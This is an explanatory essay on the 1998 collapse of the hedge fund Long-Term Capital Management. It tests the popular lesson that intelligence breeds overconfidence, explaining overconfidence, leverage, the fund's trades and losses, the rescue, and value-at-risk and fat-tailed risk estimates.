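# Overconfidence among highly intelligent people and the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management

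## The fund, the lesson drawn from it, and the terms needed to judge it

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a private investment pool for wealthy people and institutions. John Meriwether, a former vice chairman of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded it in early 1994. At Salomon he had filled a trading group with academics, believing they would outperform traders who relied on instinct, and he brought several of them to LTCM. The fund's recruits included Eric Rosenfeld, who had taught at Harvard Business School, Lawrence Hilibrand, who had a doctorate from MIT, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board (James Glassman, *Risk without Reward*, Harvard Magazine). The best known were the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in October 1997 for a method of pricing options, contracts that give their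 holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price.

The partners mainly made convergence trades. They bought one asset, sold short a similar but more expensive one (they borrowed it and sold it, planning to buy it back at a lower price), and waited for the two prices to draw together. Each trade earned little, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the end of 1997 it owed about $30 for every $1 of its own capital, according to Michael Fleming and Weiling Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*. The next year, after Russia stopped payments on its debt, prices moved apart in almost every market the fund traded, and it lost more than 90 percent of its capital, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). On September 23, 1998, fourteen banks and brokerage firms put in about $3.6 billion and took 90 percent of the fund. The Federal Reserve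 Bank of New York had called them together but lent no money. The new owners sold off most of the positions and had their money back by the end of 1999.

### How a collapse became a lesson about intelligence

Within three weeks, Charlie Munger, vice chairman of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, had drawn a lesson from LTCM's collapse. On October 14 Munger (1998), in *From the Vault*, warned foundation finance officers in Santa Monica, California, against paying for layer upon layer of investment advice, with LTCM as one of his illustrations. The passage appears in the version of the speech in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Master's Class*. He argued that careful procedures "often lead to overconfidence in their outcome". His first example was General Motors, which relied on elaborate consumer surveys and left a fourth door off a truck meant to carry five people, while its rivals had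 simply watched people get in and out of cars. His next was LTCM, which fell despite IQs "that must have averaged 160". He added that smart people often run aground "in the more difficult voyages they choose", trusting their own opinion of their talents.

The next day Munger's business partner, Warren Buffett, took a question about LTCM from students in Gainesville (Buffett, 1998, *Lecture at the University of Florida School of Business*). Buffett had made a failed offer for the fund on the morning of the rescue, and he knew most of the partners from Salomon, which he ran for a time after a bond-trading scandal. He told the students that the sixteen partners had about as high an IQ as any sixteen people working together in an American business, Microsoft included. He said they also had three or four hundred years of combined experience, and most had put the bulk of their own wealth into the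 fund, yet "essentially they went broke."

Buffett's main complaint was that the partners "risked what they did have and what they did need" for money they did not need, though people retell the story as one about clever men getting the odds wrong. He said he would refuse, at any price, to pull the trigger once on a gun held to his head with a million chambers and a single bullet. Someone can know the odds exactly and still make the partners' mistake, and Buffett said that IQ had nothing to do with it.

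Two of Buffett's other remarks come closer to the popular version. He recalled the traders telling him that a "six sigma" event wouldn't touch them. (A sigma is one standard deviation, the usual size of a fluctuation. On a bell curve, a fall of six sigmas happens about once in a billion draws.) But in the fuller transcription, Novel Investor's *Buffett's Lessons from Long Term Capital Management*, he places those conversations in his time at Salomon, which would put them before LTCM existed. He also said that people can have a blind spot about something crucial "because we know a whole lot of something else". Neither man came closer than that to blaming ability itself, and Buffett thought anyone could have such a blind spot.

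Two business partners speaking a day apart are not independent witnesses, and neither cited a test score or any measure of confidence. Roger Lowenstein's *When Genius Failed* (2000), based largely on interviews with former employees, the rescuing banks and Federal Reserve officials, established the story. His publisher advertised "the arrogance of their mathematical certainties", and Lowenstein's website describes the book as the story of "how the smartest hedge fund ever failed". Reviewers in *The New York Times* and *Business Week* both used the word "hubris".

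Ron Feldman (2000), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, dissented almost at once in a review also headed *When Genius Failed*. He thought the book told a good story but drew the wrong lesson from it. He found in Lowenstein's own reporting that the partners knew where their models were weak, argued over single trades for weeks, and interpreted the models' output instead of obeying it. He saw the collapse as a calculated bet that lost. Peter (2006), a stock speculator who blogs as Bayesian Investor, accepted the charge of overconfidence in another review titled *When Genius Failed*, but noticed that much of the trouble seemed to come from trades no model supported. He was also baffled that the models' data did not reach back to the market shocks of 1987 and 1992. The historian Niall Ferguson later made a similar complaint about the models' use of five years of data.

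The book also found readers outside finance. On a web forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to train themselves out of errors in reasoning, someone asked for books about spectacular failures. One member recommended *When Genius Failed* for the lesson that sophisticated models can make people overconfident, however clever they are. Others in the thread disagreed about the lesson. One said it was the danger of borrowing, and another said it was the way separate markets start to move together and assets become hard to sell. *The Russian Debt Default, 25 Years Later* (Earle, 2024) still attributes the collapse to "excessive leverage and academic overconfidence".

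### Four claims inside one lesson

The popular lesson runs together four claims that call for different evidence.

1. The partners were exceptionally able.
2. They underestimated tail risk, the chance of rare, very large losses.
3. They overestimated their control over their models and positions.
4. Their intelligence made these errors likelier or worse.

Claims 1 to 3 describe a particular group of people and what they did. Claim 4 is that less able people in the same positions would have erred less or lost less, which LTCM alone can't establish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that brilliant people run a hundred heavily indebted funds and people of ordinary ability run another hundred. Ten of the first hundred and twenty of the second fail because their managers misjudged rare losses and their own ability to get out in time. Claims 1 to 3 are true of each of the ten, even though brilliance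 halved the risk of ruin. People will also write books about those ten rather than the twenty, because their failures are more surprising.

The errors may not have been limited to highly intelligent people. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, writing on behalf of the main US financial regulators in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), wrote that LTCM and other market participants took losses far beyond what conventional risk models had suggested were probable. This is only weak evidence, because large banks also hire unusually able people for their trading desks.

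Claim 4 can also be true without anyone reasoning badly. In Munger's version, able people pick harder problems. A sailor who rounds Cape Horn may make fewer mistakes per mile than one who stays in the harbour and still be more likely to sink. Feldman's account of the lenders suggests another way the claim could be true. Banks asked LTCM for little collateral because they trusted the partners' names and did not examine the positions, so a reputation for intelligence let the fund borrow more cheaply, whether or not the partners deserved it. Only Buffett's blind spot involves knowledge making judgement worse, and that is probably what most people have in mind when they cite the case.

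### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score compares a person's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge problems with that of other people the same age. Test makers scale the results so that the average is 100 and, on most tests, the standard deviation is 15. A score of 160 is therefore four standard deviations above average. About one person in 30,000 scores that high, and 160 is near the highest score the standard adult tests can give. A group of sixteen colleagues who averaged 160 would be extremely unusual.

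Munger cited no IQ test, and no scores for the partners are on record. Their doctorates, professorships, seat at the Federal Reserve and Nobel prize are good evidence of high ability, but they don't establish any particular score. Careers also reward things other than ability, quite possibly including self-assurance, so a group of eminent people may be more confident than others with the same scores. IQ tests don't measure how sure people are of their answers, but experiments can test whether high scorers judge their own accuracy better than other people do.

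### Three kinds of overconfidence

Don Moore and Paul Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found that psychologists had been using one word for three different errors. Overestimation means overrating one's own performance, control or chance of success. Jason Collins, in *Overconfident about overconfidence*, gives the example of professional golfers, who typically believe they sink about 75 percent of six-foot putts when the average is closer to 55. Overplacement means overrating oneself relative to others. For example, 93 percent of American drivers rate themselves better than average. A few terrible drivers could pull the average down far enough to make most of them right, but no more than half can be better than the median. Overprecision means being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When people give a range they are 90 percent sure contains the answer to a question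 such as how long the Nile is, the range contains it less than half the time.

These errors don't always occur together, and Moore and Healy explain why without assuming that people are vain. Someone takes a ten-question quiz expecting everybody to score about 5. Her score depends on how easy the quiz is and on her own skill or luck, and her impression of that score includes some error. If she seems to have done surprisingly well, she reasonably attributes part of the surprise to that error and lowers her estimate of her score towards 5. She puts her estimate of other people's scores even closer to 5, because part of the surprise may also come from her own skill or luck.

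If the variances are 2 for the ease of the quiz, 1 for skill and luck, and 1 for error, Bayes's rule moves her estimate of her own score (2 + 1)/4, or three quarters, of the way from what she expected before the quiz to her impression of how she did. It moves her estimate of everyone else's score 2/4, or half, of the way. If the quiz was easy and everybody got 9, she guesses 8 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her score and overplaces herself. If it was hard and everybody got 1, she guesses 2 for herself and 3 for the others, so she overestimates her score and underplaces herself.

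Moore and Healy describe overprecision as the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence. They also note that underestimation is most likely on easy tasks and among the especially skilled, which counts against the idea that talent itself inflates people's view of themselves.

For LTCM, claim 2 is mainly a charge of overprecision, meaning too narrow a range of expected outcomes, while claim 3 is a charge of overestimation. Munger's line about superior talents adds a charge of overplacement. Evidence for one of these forms of overconfidence does not carry over to the others. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, complains that stories of someone's fall tend to mix these forms together, and that hardly anyone assessed the overconfidence beforehand. That fits the LTCM story, which rests on remembered remarks, the fund's risk figures and the size of its bets.

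### Calibration, control, tail risk and leverage

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70 percent chance. In an experiment that Moore and Healy describe, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people questions such as whether absinthe was a liqueur or a precious stone, and how likely they were to be right, from 50 to 100 percent. People's confidence exceeded their accuracy. Measuring calibration takes many judgements, and LTCM offers only one collapse. When someone gives a disaster a one in a thousand chance and it happens, the forecast may have been bad or the person may have been unlucky, although bad luck is harder to believe in when the stated chance is smaller.

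The illusion of control is a form of overestimation in which people exaggerate their influence over outcomes that depend partly on chance or on others. Dice players, for example, may throw hard when they want a high number. People overestimate their control most when they have little, and tend to underestimate it when they have a lot. For a fund, the control that matters is the ability to shrink a losing position. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that the models in use had implicitly assumed firms could do this, and that in August 1998 many markets became so hard to trade in that firms could not cut their positions quickly without adding to their losses.

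Tail risk is the risk of a rare, extreme loss, named for the thin far end, or tail, of a graph of possible outcomes. A homeowner learns very little about the odds of a house fire from twenty years without one, and a few good years of trading are similarly weak evidence about the odds of an extreme loss.

Leverage is the ratio of an investor's total positions to their own capital. The higher it is, the larger the share of that capital a loss in the tail wipes out. Feldman's example is a sister and brother who each buy a $150,000 house. She pays cash, while he puts down $10,000 and borrows the rest, so his leverage is 15 to 1. If each house gains $5,000 in value, she makes 3.3 percent on her money and he makes 50 percent. If each loses $10,000, she loses 7 percent and he loses all of his capital.

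The Working Group calculated a leverage ratio of more than 25 to 1 for LTCM by dividing its assets at the end of August 1998, over $125 billion, by the $4.8 billion of capital it had at the start of the year. At 25 to 1, a 4 percent fall in the assets, with no offsetting gain on the short positions, wipes out the capital. The ratio also rises without any new borrowing as losses reduce capital, which explains some of the much higher figures in circulation. The Investments Blog's *Charlie Munger on LTCM & Overconfidence* (2010) gives about 250 to 1, dividing $100 billion of assets by the roughly $400 million of capital left just before the rescue. That ratio describes the fund's last days and is little evidence of how the partners had chosen to run it.

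## How the fund made its money and lost it

### A trade in two Treasury bonds

Each of the trades behind those leverage ratios looked safe on its own. Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO) found in *Long-Term Capital Management* that the two securities in a convergence trade were almost perfect substitutes, differing only in their tax treatment or in how easy they were to resell. The fund expected their prices to meet by a date known in advance.

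The best-known version uses two 30-year US Treasury bonds. Traders like the newest issue because it is the easiest to resell, so they pay slightly more for it than for the issue before, although the same government owes the money on both. A more expensive bond gives its buyer a lower yield, which is the yearly return from holding it until the government repays it. In the 1990s the yields of the two newest 30-year bonds seldom differed by much more than a tenth of a percentage point, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006) in *Arbitrage*, a chapter that draws on his interviews with several partners. With invented but realistic numbers, the trade goes like this:

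1. The fund buys $1 billion of the older bond, which yields 6.05 percent. It borrows about $980 million of the price and gives the lender the bond as security. Traders call the $20 million that the lender won't advance a haircut.
2. It borrows $1 billion of the newer bond, which yields 6.00 percent, and sells it.
3. It waits. If interest rates in general rise by a percentage point, the fund loses about $125 million on the bond it owns. It gains about as much on the bond it owes, because it can now buy that one back more cheaply.
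4. The Treasury issues another 30-year bond and traders move on to it. The bond that the fund sold short loses most of its premium, and the gap between the two yields shrinks from 0.05 points to 0.02.
5. The fund buys back the bond it owes and returns it, sells the bond it owns and repays the loan.

At these yields, a 30-year bond's price changes by about 0.14 percent for every hundredth of a point change in yield, so the fund makes about $4 million before borrowing costs. That is only 0.4 percent of $1 billion, but about 20 percent of the $20 million the fund put in. If the gap widens to 0.20 points instead, the fund loses about $21 million, which is more than it put in.

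### Swaps, twin shares and options

LTCM held about 10,000 swaps by the time of its crisis. In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on an agreed sum, one at a fixed rate and the other at a rate that moves with the market. Neither hands over the sum itself. The swap spread is the amount by which the fixed rate on swaps exceeds the yield on a government bond of similar length.

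MacKenzie works through one trade in which LTCM's position came to $5 billion. The fund held government bonds, mostly with borrowed money, and made swaps in which it paid a fixed rate and received a floating one. Suppose, again using invented rates, that the bonds paid 6.5 percent and the fund paid 6.7 percent on the swaps, a loss of 0.2 percentage points. If it also received 5.7 percent on the swaps and paid 5.4 percent on its loan, a gain of 0.3 points, it would earn a tenth of a percent a year while it held the trade. It could also close the trade early at a profit if the swap spread widened, because it had locked in the smaller spread.

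The trade tied up $100 million to $125 million of LTCM's capital, with about $50 million for the haircut and $50 million to $75 million in reserve in case prices moved the wrong way. The position was therefore 40 to 50 times that capital. The trade made $35 million in eight months or less, a return of 0.7 percent on the position and 28 to 35 percent on the capital.

The partners had good reasons to think such trades carried little risk. A general rise or fall in interest rates affected both halves about equally, and the other parties to the swaps were mostly big banks. If the spread moved the wrong way, the fund could wait until the bond matured and the swap expired, by which time a trade of this kind has to make a profit. That required the fund to hold the position until then, but it had borrowed most of the money from lenders who could ask for more collateral before then.

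GAO's investigators used the term "convergence trade" only for positions with a foreseeable end date, and much of LTCM's trading did not fit that definition. In relative-value trades, the two prices should move closer together, but not by any particular time. For example, Royal Dutch and Shell shared the income of a single oil group in a fixed 60 to 40 ratio, yet in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 percent more than the ratio justified. LTCM bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch short, expecting a change in British tax law to close the gap.

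Other trades depended on a pricing model being right. Banks that sold stock-market products with a guaranteed minimum wanted long-dated options to protect themselves, and their demand drove up the price. An option costs more when people expect bigger swings in the underlying asset, so traders can use its price to calculate the size of swing it implies, called implied volatility. In 1997, five-year options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, implied swings of 20 percent a year or more, while the index had been swinging by 10 to 13 percent. LTCM sold the options and hedged them with index futures, in effect insuring others against turbulent stock markets.

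### Four good years and a payout

Accounts of LTCM's returns often mix figures from before and after the partners' fees, which were among the highest in the industry. Edwards (1999) reports in *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* that the fund charged 2 percent of assets a year plus 25 percent of profits. In 1995 the fund earned 59 percent before fees. Subtracting the 2 percent fee and then a quarter of the remaining 57 percent leaves 42.75 percent, almost exactly what investors received.

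| Year | Return before fees | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 (from February) | 28.1% | 19.9% |
| 1995 | 59.0% | 42.8% |
| 1996 | 61.5% | 40.8% |
| 1997 | about 25% | 17% |

The figures for 1994 to 1996 come from MacKenzie and the 17 percent from Fleming and Liu. The 25 percent is an estimate made by reversing the fee calculation.

At the end of 1997 the partners returned about $2.7 billion to investors, which cut the fund's capital by 36 percent. They apparently kept the positions the same size, which the President's Working Group on Financial Markets described as a decision to raise leverage. Eight days after the rescue, William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that "Perhaps their success went to their heads", citing the growing positions and the payout (McDonough, 1998).

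The leverage figures support him only in part. The fund had about $126 billion of assets on $6.7 billion of capital in August 1997, or about 19 to 1. The payout raised the ratio to 28 to 1 by the end of the year, which GAO found was in line with the fund's ratios at the end of 1995 and 1996. The partners had returned to a level of borrowing that had worked for them before, but they did so after a year of lower returns. These ratios also leave out swaps, options and other derivatives, where much of the fund's risk lay.

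The fund started 1998 with about $4.7 billion of its own capital, or equity, and about $124.5 billion of debt, so it held about $129 billion of assets. If the assets lost 1 percent, with no matching gain on the short positions, the fund would lose $1.29 billion, or 27 percent of its equity. If the $2.7 billion had still been in the fund, the same loss would have been 17 percent of equity.

If LTCM lost half its equity and kept its positions, it would have about $127 billion of assets on $2.35 billion of equity, a leverage ratio of 54 to 1, and would lose 54 percent of its remaining equity if its assets fell another 1 percent. To get back to 27 to 1, it would have to sell more than $60 billion of assets, probably into the market that had just caused the loss.

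### The losses of 1998

After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, US government bonds were expensive compared with other bonds. LTCM bet that the gap would narrow as markets settled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999). The gap did not narrow in the spring, and the fund lost 6.4 percent in May and 10.1 percent in June, its worst month up to then.

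On July 7 Salomon Brothers announced that it was closing its American bond-arbitrage desk, which Meriwether had once run. The desk had lost about $200 million that year, and Salomon's new owner, the Travelers group, wanted less risk. Costas Kaplanis, Salomon's head of global arbitrage, told MacKenzie that he had advised against the closure. Salomon gave the job of selling the positions to a desk that didn't have to answer for the losses, so that desk sold quickly. LTCM and other firms that had followed it into these trades held many of the same positions, and the sales pushed prices against all of them. At the end of July the fund still had $4.1 billion.

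On August 17 Russia devalued the ruble and stopped payments on its ruble debt. Many investors had expected it to print the money instead. LTCM had little invested in Russia and lost only a modest amount there, but firms with bigger Russian losses sold other holdings to raise cash. A flight to liquidity began, with investors rushing into the assets that are easiest to sell. These were mostly assets LTCM had sold short, while it owned the ones investors were selling. By September 18 the yield on the longest Treasury bond was at a thirty-year low.

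The fund lost $550 million on August 21 alone, as swap spreads in the United States and Britain widened sharply and a merger it had bet on, between the telecom equipment makers Ciena and Tellabs, fell through. Over the month it lost $1.8 billion, or 44 percent of its capital. The fund had lost about half its equity while its positions stayed roughly the same size, so it ended August with $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, a leverage ratio of about 54 to 1.

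LTCM could still have survived after August. It had about $4 billion of working capital, including an almost unused credit line, and only $2.1 billion of it was tied up in financing positions. Its trades also looked better than ever on paper. The premium on Royal Dutch shares had gone above 17 percent at times, so an investor who could wait for it to disappear stood to make more than before.

On September 2 Meriwether wrote to the investors that the fund had lost 52 percent since January and invited them to put in more money. Robert Merton told MacKenzie that the letter was on the internet within five minutes. Traders now marked down whatever they thought LTCM owned. The fund held a few hurricane bonds, which let insurers pass on the risk of storm damage. The price of these bonds fell 20 percent on September 2, though the chance of a hurricane had not changed.

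The fund's trading partners did more direct damage. Each day LTCM and the bank on the other side of a contract revalued it at current prices, and whichever side had lost handed over collateral. By September few people were trading, so a bank could choose from a wide range of plausible prices. A bank that expected LTCM to fail had an incentive to choose a price that brought in more collateral. One banker, whom MacKenzie quotes from a book by Nicholas Dunbar, described doing this with index options. Such valuations cost the fund about $1 billion on its options, nearly half of what it lost in September.

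On September 21 the fund lost another $500 million, and Bear Stearns, the firm that processed its trades, demanded more collateral. The Working Group concluded that further losses could have forced the fund to default as early as September 23.

### Which trades lost the money

Lowenstein breaks the losses down by type of trade in *When Genius Failed*. They come to about $4.5 billion.

| Type of trade | Loss |
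|---|---|
| Swaps | $1.6 billion |
| Stock-market volatility (mainly the index options) | $1.3 billion |
| Russia and other emerging markets | $430 million |
| Bets on the direction of markets in developed countries | $371 million |
| Pairs of shares, such as Royal Dutch and Shell | $286 million |
| Differences between bonds of different lengths | $215 million |
| S&P 500 stocks | $203 million |
| High-risk corporate bonds | $100 million |

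Swaps and volatility trades account for almost two thirds of the fund's losses, and MacKenzie gives about the same share. Russia and other emerging markets account for about a tenth, so the story that clever men put too much money into Russia is mostly wrong.

LTCM's two biggest losses came from seemingly small changes in swap spreads and in the volatility implied by stock index options. From June–July to September, the average American swap spread rose from 0.41 to 0.64 percentage points and the British one from 0.52 to 0.92. LTCM had bet that both would narrow, the opposite of its bet in MacKenzie's example. On a $5 billion position in nine-year swaps, the American rise would cost roughly $80 million, and the fund had set aside only $100 million to $125 million for the trade of that size in MacKenzie's example. The volatility implied by five-year S&P 500 options rose from 23 to 30.3 percent.

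Swap spreads, option prices and an oil company's shares usually have little to do with each other. The Working Group found that LTCM had spread its trades across the world's markets but had not varied its strategy much. Almost everywhere, it was betting that the extra return people demand for holding risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink. This is the best evidence in the official reports that the partners underestimated tail risk. It points to a mistake about how the trades would behave together but doesn't show that they misjudged each trade. The Working Group was writing with hindsight, however, and attributed the same mistake to LTCM's lenders and trading partners.

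The fund had great difficulty reducing its positions in August and September, partly because they were so large. Several of its futures positions exceeded 5 percent of all outstanding contracts in their markets, and a few were well above 10 percent. Selling positions that large moves the price, and the Working Group found that LTCM's models had underestimated this effect.

### The rescue and who paid for it

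LTCM's partners called McDonough on September 18 to say they could not raise new money. Two days later, officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited the fund's offices in Connecticut and learned that its positions were much bigger than other traders imagined. McDonough worried about what would happen if more than 75 banks and firms all closed their contracts with LTCM at once. He feared that prices would lurch, people who had never dealt with the fund would lose money too, and some markets might stop working for days. LTCM itself estimated that its top 17 trading partners could lose a total of $3 billion to $5 billion. The GAO reported that losses of that size would not have bankrupted any of the major ones.

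The bankers were about to discuss a joint rescue on the morning of September 23 when Buffett's offer arrived. His company, Berkshire Hathaway, was to put in $3 billion, the insurer American International Group $700 million and the investment bank Goldman Sachs $300 million. The group would pay $250 million for the fund, which had been worth $4.7 billion in January. LTCM had about an hour to answer. Its officials said they could not sell without the investors' approval, which they had no time to get, and the offer lapsed.

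The fourteen rescuers then agreed on how much each would contribute to the $3.6 billion. Eleven put in about $300 million each, Société Générale $125 million, and Paribas and Lehman Brothers $100 million each, according to the GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000). Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole declined.

The sixteen partners owned about a third of the fund in early 1998, a stake worth about $1.6 billion. By November it was worth $30 million. The stake is good evidence that they believed their own estimates of the risk, because people who thought they were gambling recklessly would hardly have left so much of their own money in. They could still have been too sure of those estimates, which would be overprecision.

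Outside investors' returns depended on when they got out. A dollar invested at the start would have grown to about $2.80 after fees by the end of 1997. The money the partners returned that December was safe from the fund's later losses, while each dollar that stayed in was worth about 9 cents by the time of the rescue. Some investors who had reportedly wanted to stay in ended up better off because of the payout.

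Under its new owners, the fund's value rose by about 22 percent after fees between late September 1998 and the end of April 1999, but the gain had slipped to 14 percent by the end of June. The fund returned $1 billion to the fourteen firms that summer, another $1.6 billion in September and $925 million in December. The original partners stayed on to run the positions under the firms' supervision, and several of them later started a new fund, JWM Partners.

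This recovery suggests that many of the trades were sound for an owner who could wait. It does not prove this, because the rescue itself changed prices. The panic eased once traders saw that nobody was going to sell the positions in a hurry and the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates in September and again in October. The recovery also makes the December 1997 payout look worse. If the fund had kept the $2.7 billion and lost the same $4.6 billion, it would still have had about $2.8 billion, and its trading partners would have had less reason to fear its collapse and press it for collateral.

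### What the lenders did not check

LTCM could not have borrowed so much without lenient lenders. They often asked for no deposit at the start of a contract. They agreed to hand over collateral when prices moved in LTCM's favor, a privilege they usually kept for borrowers with high credit ratings. They also let losses grow quite large before either side had to pay. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a GAO report, found that the banks and securities firms had failed to enforce their own rules for managing risk. Most relied on the collateral they held and made little attempt to find out what the fund was doing.

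Regulators gave three reasons for this. The first was trust in the partners' names, which Feldman also described and the regulators called a halo effect. The second was that banks were competing for profitable business with hedge funds, and the third was that years of prosperity had made lenders everywhere less careful.

After the crisis, however, regulators found that banks had also relaxed their standards for other large hedge funds, GAO reported. Those funds didn't have LTCM's Nobel laureates, so prestige was probably not the main reason. Some firms had refused to deal with LTCM despite its partners' fame. LTCM officials said these firms believed the fund would not tell them enough about its strategies.

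High leverage was normal on Wall Street. GAO's comparison listed leverage ratios of 28 to 1 for LTCM, 34 to 1 for Goldman Sachs, 30 to 1 for Merrill Lynch and 22 to 1 for Morgan Stanley. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities firms, objected that those firms owned less volatile assets and, unlike hedge funds, had to meet capital requirements. The firms also had other income to cover losses in a bad month. Leverage ratios alone therefore don't show whether LTCM's partners took more risk than the other firms.

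Government officials had some of the same information and missed the danger too. In March 1998, LTCM sent the Commodity Futures Trading Commission year-end accounts that showed its leverage and its huge derivatives positions. The commission's staff found nothing in them to question. Days before the visit to Connecticut, Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a House committee that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money".

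LTCM gave its lenders balance sheets and income statements that revealed little about where its risks were concentrated. The lenders accepted this because of the partners' stature, the fund's record and the profits they hoped to make from it. The Working Group concluded that the only real limit on the fund's size and borrowing was the one its own managers chose. They had a reason to set it high, because they took a quarter of the profits and could raise the return on each dollar of capital by borrowing more.

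## What the fund's risk calculations said and how far the losses exceeded them

The amount LTCM's partners borrowed depended on how much risk they thought they were taking. They measured that risk with a method the big banks also used, and their estimates can be compared with the fund's losses in 1998.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. A trader with a one-day VaR of $10 million at 99 percent confidence expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year, but VaR does not indicate how much more.

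If gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and average out near zero, the calculation takes one line:

VaR = z × σ × √T

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single day's result and T is the number of days. On a bell curve, 1 percent of results lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so z is 2.33 at 99 percent confidence. The square root is based on assuming that one day's result doesn't help predict the next. Good and bad days then partly cancel, so risk grows more slowly than time.

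The finance professor Philippe Jorion reconstructed LTCM's risk from public information and concluded in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management* (2000) that the fund had severely underestimated it by relying on recent history and concentrating its risks. In *Value-at-Risk*, a fund manager's chapter hostile to the whole method, Rahl takes the basic figure from Jorion: a standard deviation of $45 million a day. The one-day VaR is 2.33 × $45 million, or $105 million. A month has about 21 trading days, and the square root of 21 is 4.58, so the monthly standard deviation is $206 million and the monthly VaR is $480 million. LTCM gave its investors these figures. Against capital of $4.7 billion, they meant the fund would lose more than a tenth of its money in only one month out of a hundred.

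### How LTCM arrived at its numbers

The partners adjusted the estimates they drew from past prices. Eric Rosenfeld told MacKenzie, for *Arbitrage*, that they expected the US swap spread to settle at around 0.30 percentage points. Its past fluctuations had a standard deviation of about 0.12 points a year, which the partners raised to 0.15 to be careful.

For a fund with many trades, the correlations between them matter more than the risk of any single trade. Correlation measures how closely two things move together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for moving in lockstep. In five years of data, LTCM found correlations of 0.1 or less between its trades. The partners knew that they and their imitators would make the trades somewhat correlated by trading in the same markets, so they assumed a correlation of about 0.3 in their analyses.

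LTCM's model gave an estimated volatility, or yearly standard deviation, of 14.5 percent of the fund's value. (Jorion's $45 million a day is about $714 million a year, or 15 percent of $4.7 billion, so the two accounts agree.) LTCM had told investors to expect 20 percent, according to a 1999 Harvard case by André Perold that MacKenzie draws on. Until 1998, the actual volatility was 11 percent, lower than both figures.

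LTCM had also given investors odds for particular losses, which Feridun (2005), in *Value at Risk*, takes from Lowenstein's book. It expected to lose 5 percent or more in about one month in five, 10 percent or more in about one month in ten, and 20 percent or more in one year in fifty. A bell curve with annual volatility of 20 percent and no average profit puts a monthly loss of 10 percent or more at one month in 24, so LTCM considered such a loss more likely than the textbook calculation does. The 10.1 percent loss of June 1998 was consistent with LTCM's monthly odds, but its yearly estimate failed when the fund lost more than 90 percent in under nine months.

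Feridun also writes that the partners sought the highest expected return that kept the fund's measured risk no greater than that of the US securities market. Between two trades with the same expected profit, this method favours the one with the lower measured risk, which may be safer or may carry risks that the measure misses. Errors in measuring risk that would cancel out in a random set of trades therefore accumulate in a set chosen this way.

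### August 1998 in standard deviations

By Jorion's figures, the fund lost about $1.71 billion in August, or 8.3 times its monthly standard deviation of $206 million. Rahl does the same calculation for the worst single day, August 21, when the fund lost $550 million, or 12.2 times its daily standard deviation of $45 million.

On a bell curve, the chance of a result at least 8.3 standard deviations below the average is about 5 in 100 quadrillion (5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷). With one draw a month, it should happen once in 1,600 trillion years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Rahl gives 80 trillion years, and other accounts give 800 trillion. The 800 trillion figure is right if gains of the same size also count, which doubles the probability. The 80 trillion figure appears to be missing a zero.

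Feridun and a McGraw Hill textbook note, among others, put the August loss at 10 standard deviations rather than 8.3. Both figures probably come from the same estimate of risk, a monthly standard deviation of $206 million, which was 4.4 percent of the fund's January capital. In August the fund lost about 44 or 45 percent of the capital it still had at the start of the month, and 45 divided by 4.4 is roughly 10. But the fund's risk in dollars had not shrunk with its capital, so 8.3 is the fairer figure.

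The Independent quoted Michael Mussa, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, as calling the market movements ten "standard deviations out in the distribution". He also said the model would predict such movements once in a thousand years. On a bell curve, the worst month in a thousand years is only about 3.8 standard deviations out, so Mussa either had a very different curve in mind or was using both phrases to mean "very unlikely".

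The figure of 1,600 trillion years is not a credible estimate of how rare August 1998 was. Cook makes the general point in *Sigmas and Student* that after an event six standard deviations from the mean, a faulty model is a more likely explanation than a freak event. If someone had been 99.9 percent sure of LTCM's bell curve before August, and had given the remaining 0.1 percent to a rival model in which such a month comes once a century, Bayes's rule would put the odds after August at about 16 billion to one in favour of the rival. Still believing in the bell curve would have required far greater certainty beforehand.

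### Fat tails

A fat-tailed distribution is one in which extreme results occur far more often than on a bell curve with the same standard deviation. Changes in market prices follow such distributions. Over about 29,000 trading days of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, from 1896 to 2011, Rahl counted 202 daily moves of more than four standard deviations, where a bell curve predicts about two. Part of this excess comes from combining calm decades with volatile ones, since a move that was ordinary in a volatile decade looks extreme when measured against the whole period. But the tails were also fatter than a bell curve's within every decade.

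Using a fat-tailed curve instead of a bell curve can greatly change the estimated odds of an extreme market move. GlobalCapital's *Taking the Tiger by the Tail* compares the two for the dollar's largest one-day fall against the yen on record, 5.5 percent. The bell curve predicts such a fall once in 10 million years, and a fat-tailed curve fitted to the data predicts one every 19 years.

The August loss is harder to explain. In the table, the monthly standard deviation stays at $206 million and only the shape of the curve changes. Student's t is a family of fat-tailed curves whose tails get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases.

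| Shape of the monthly results | A loss of 8.3 standard deviations comes once in |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1,600 trillion years |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | about 560 years |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | about 230 years |
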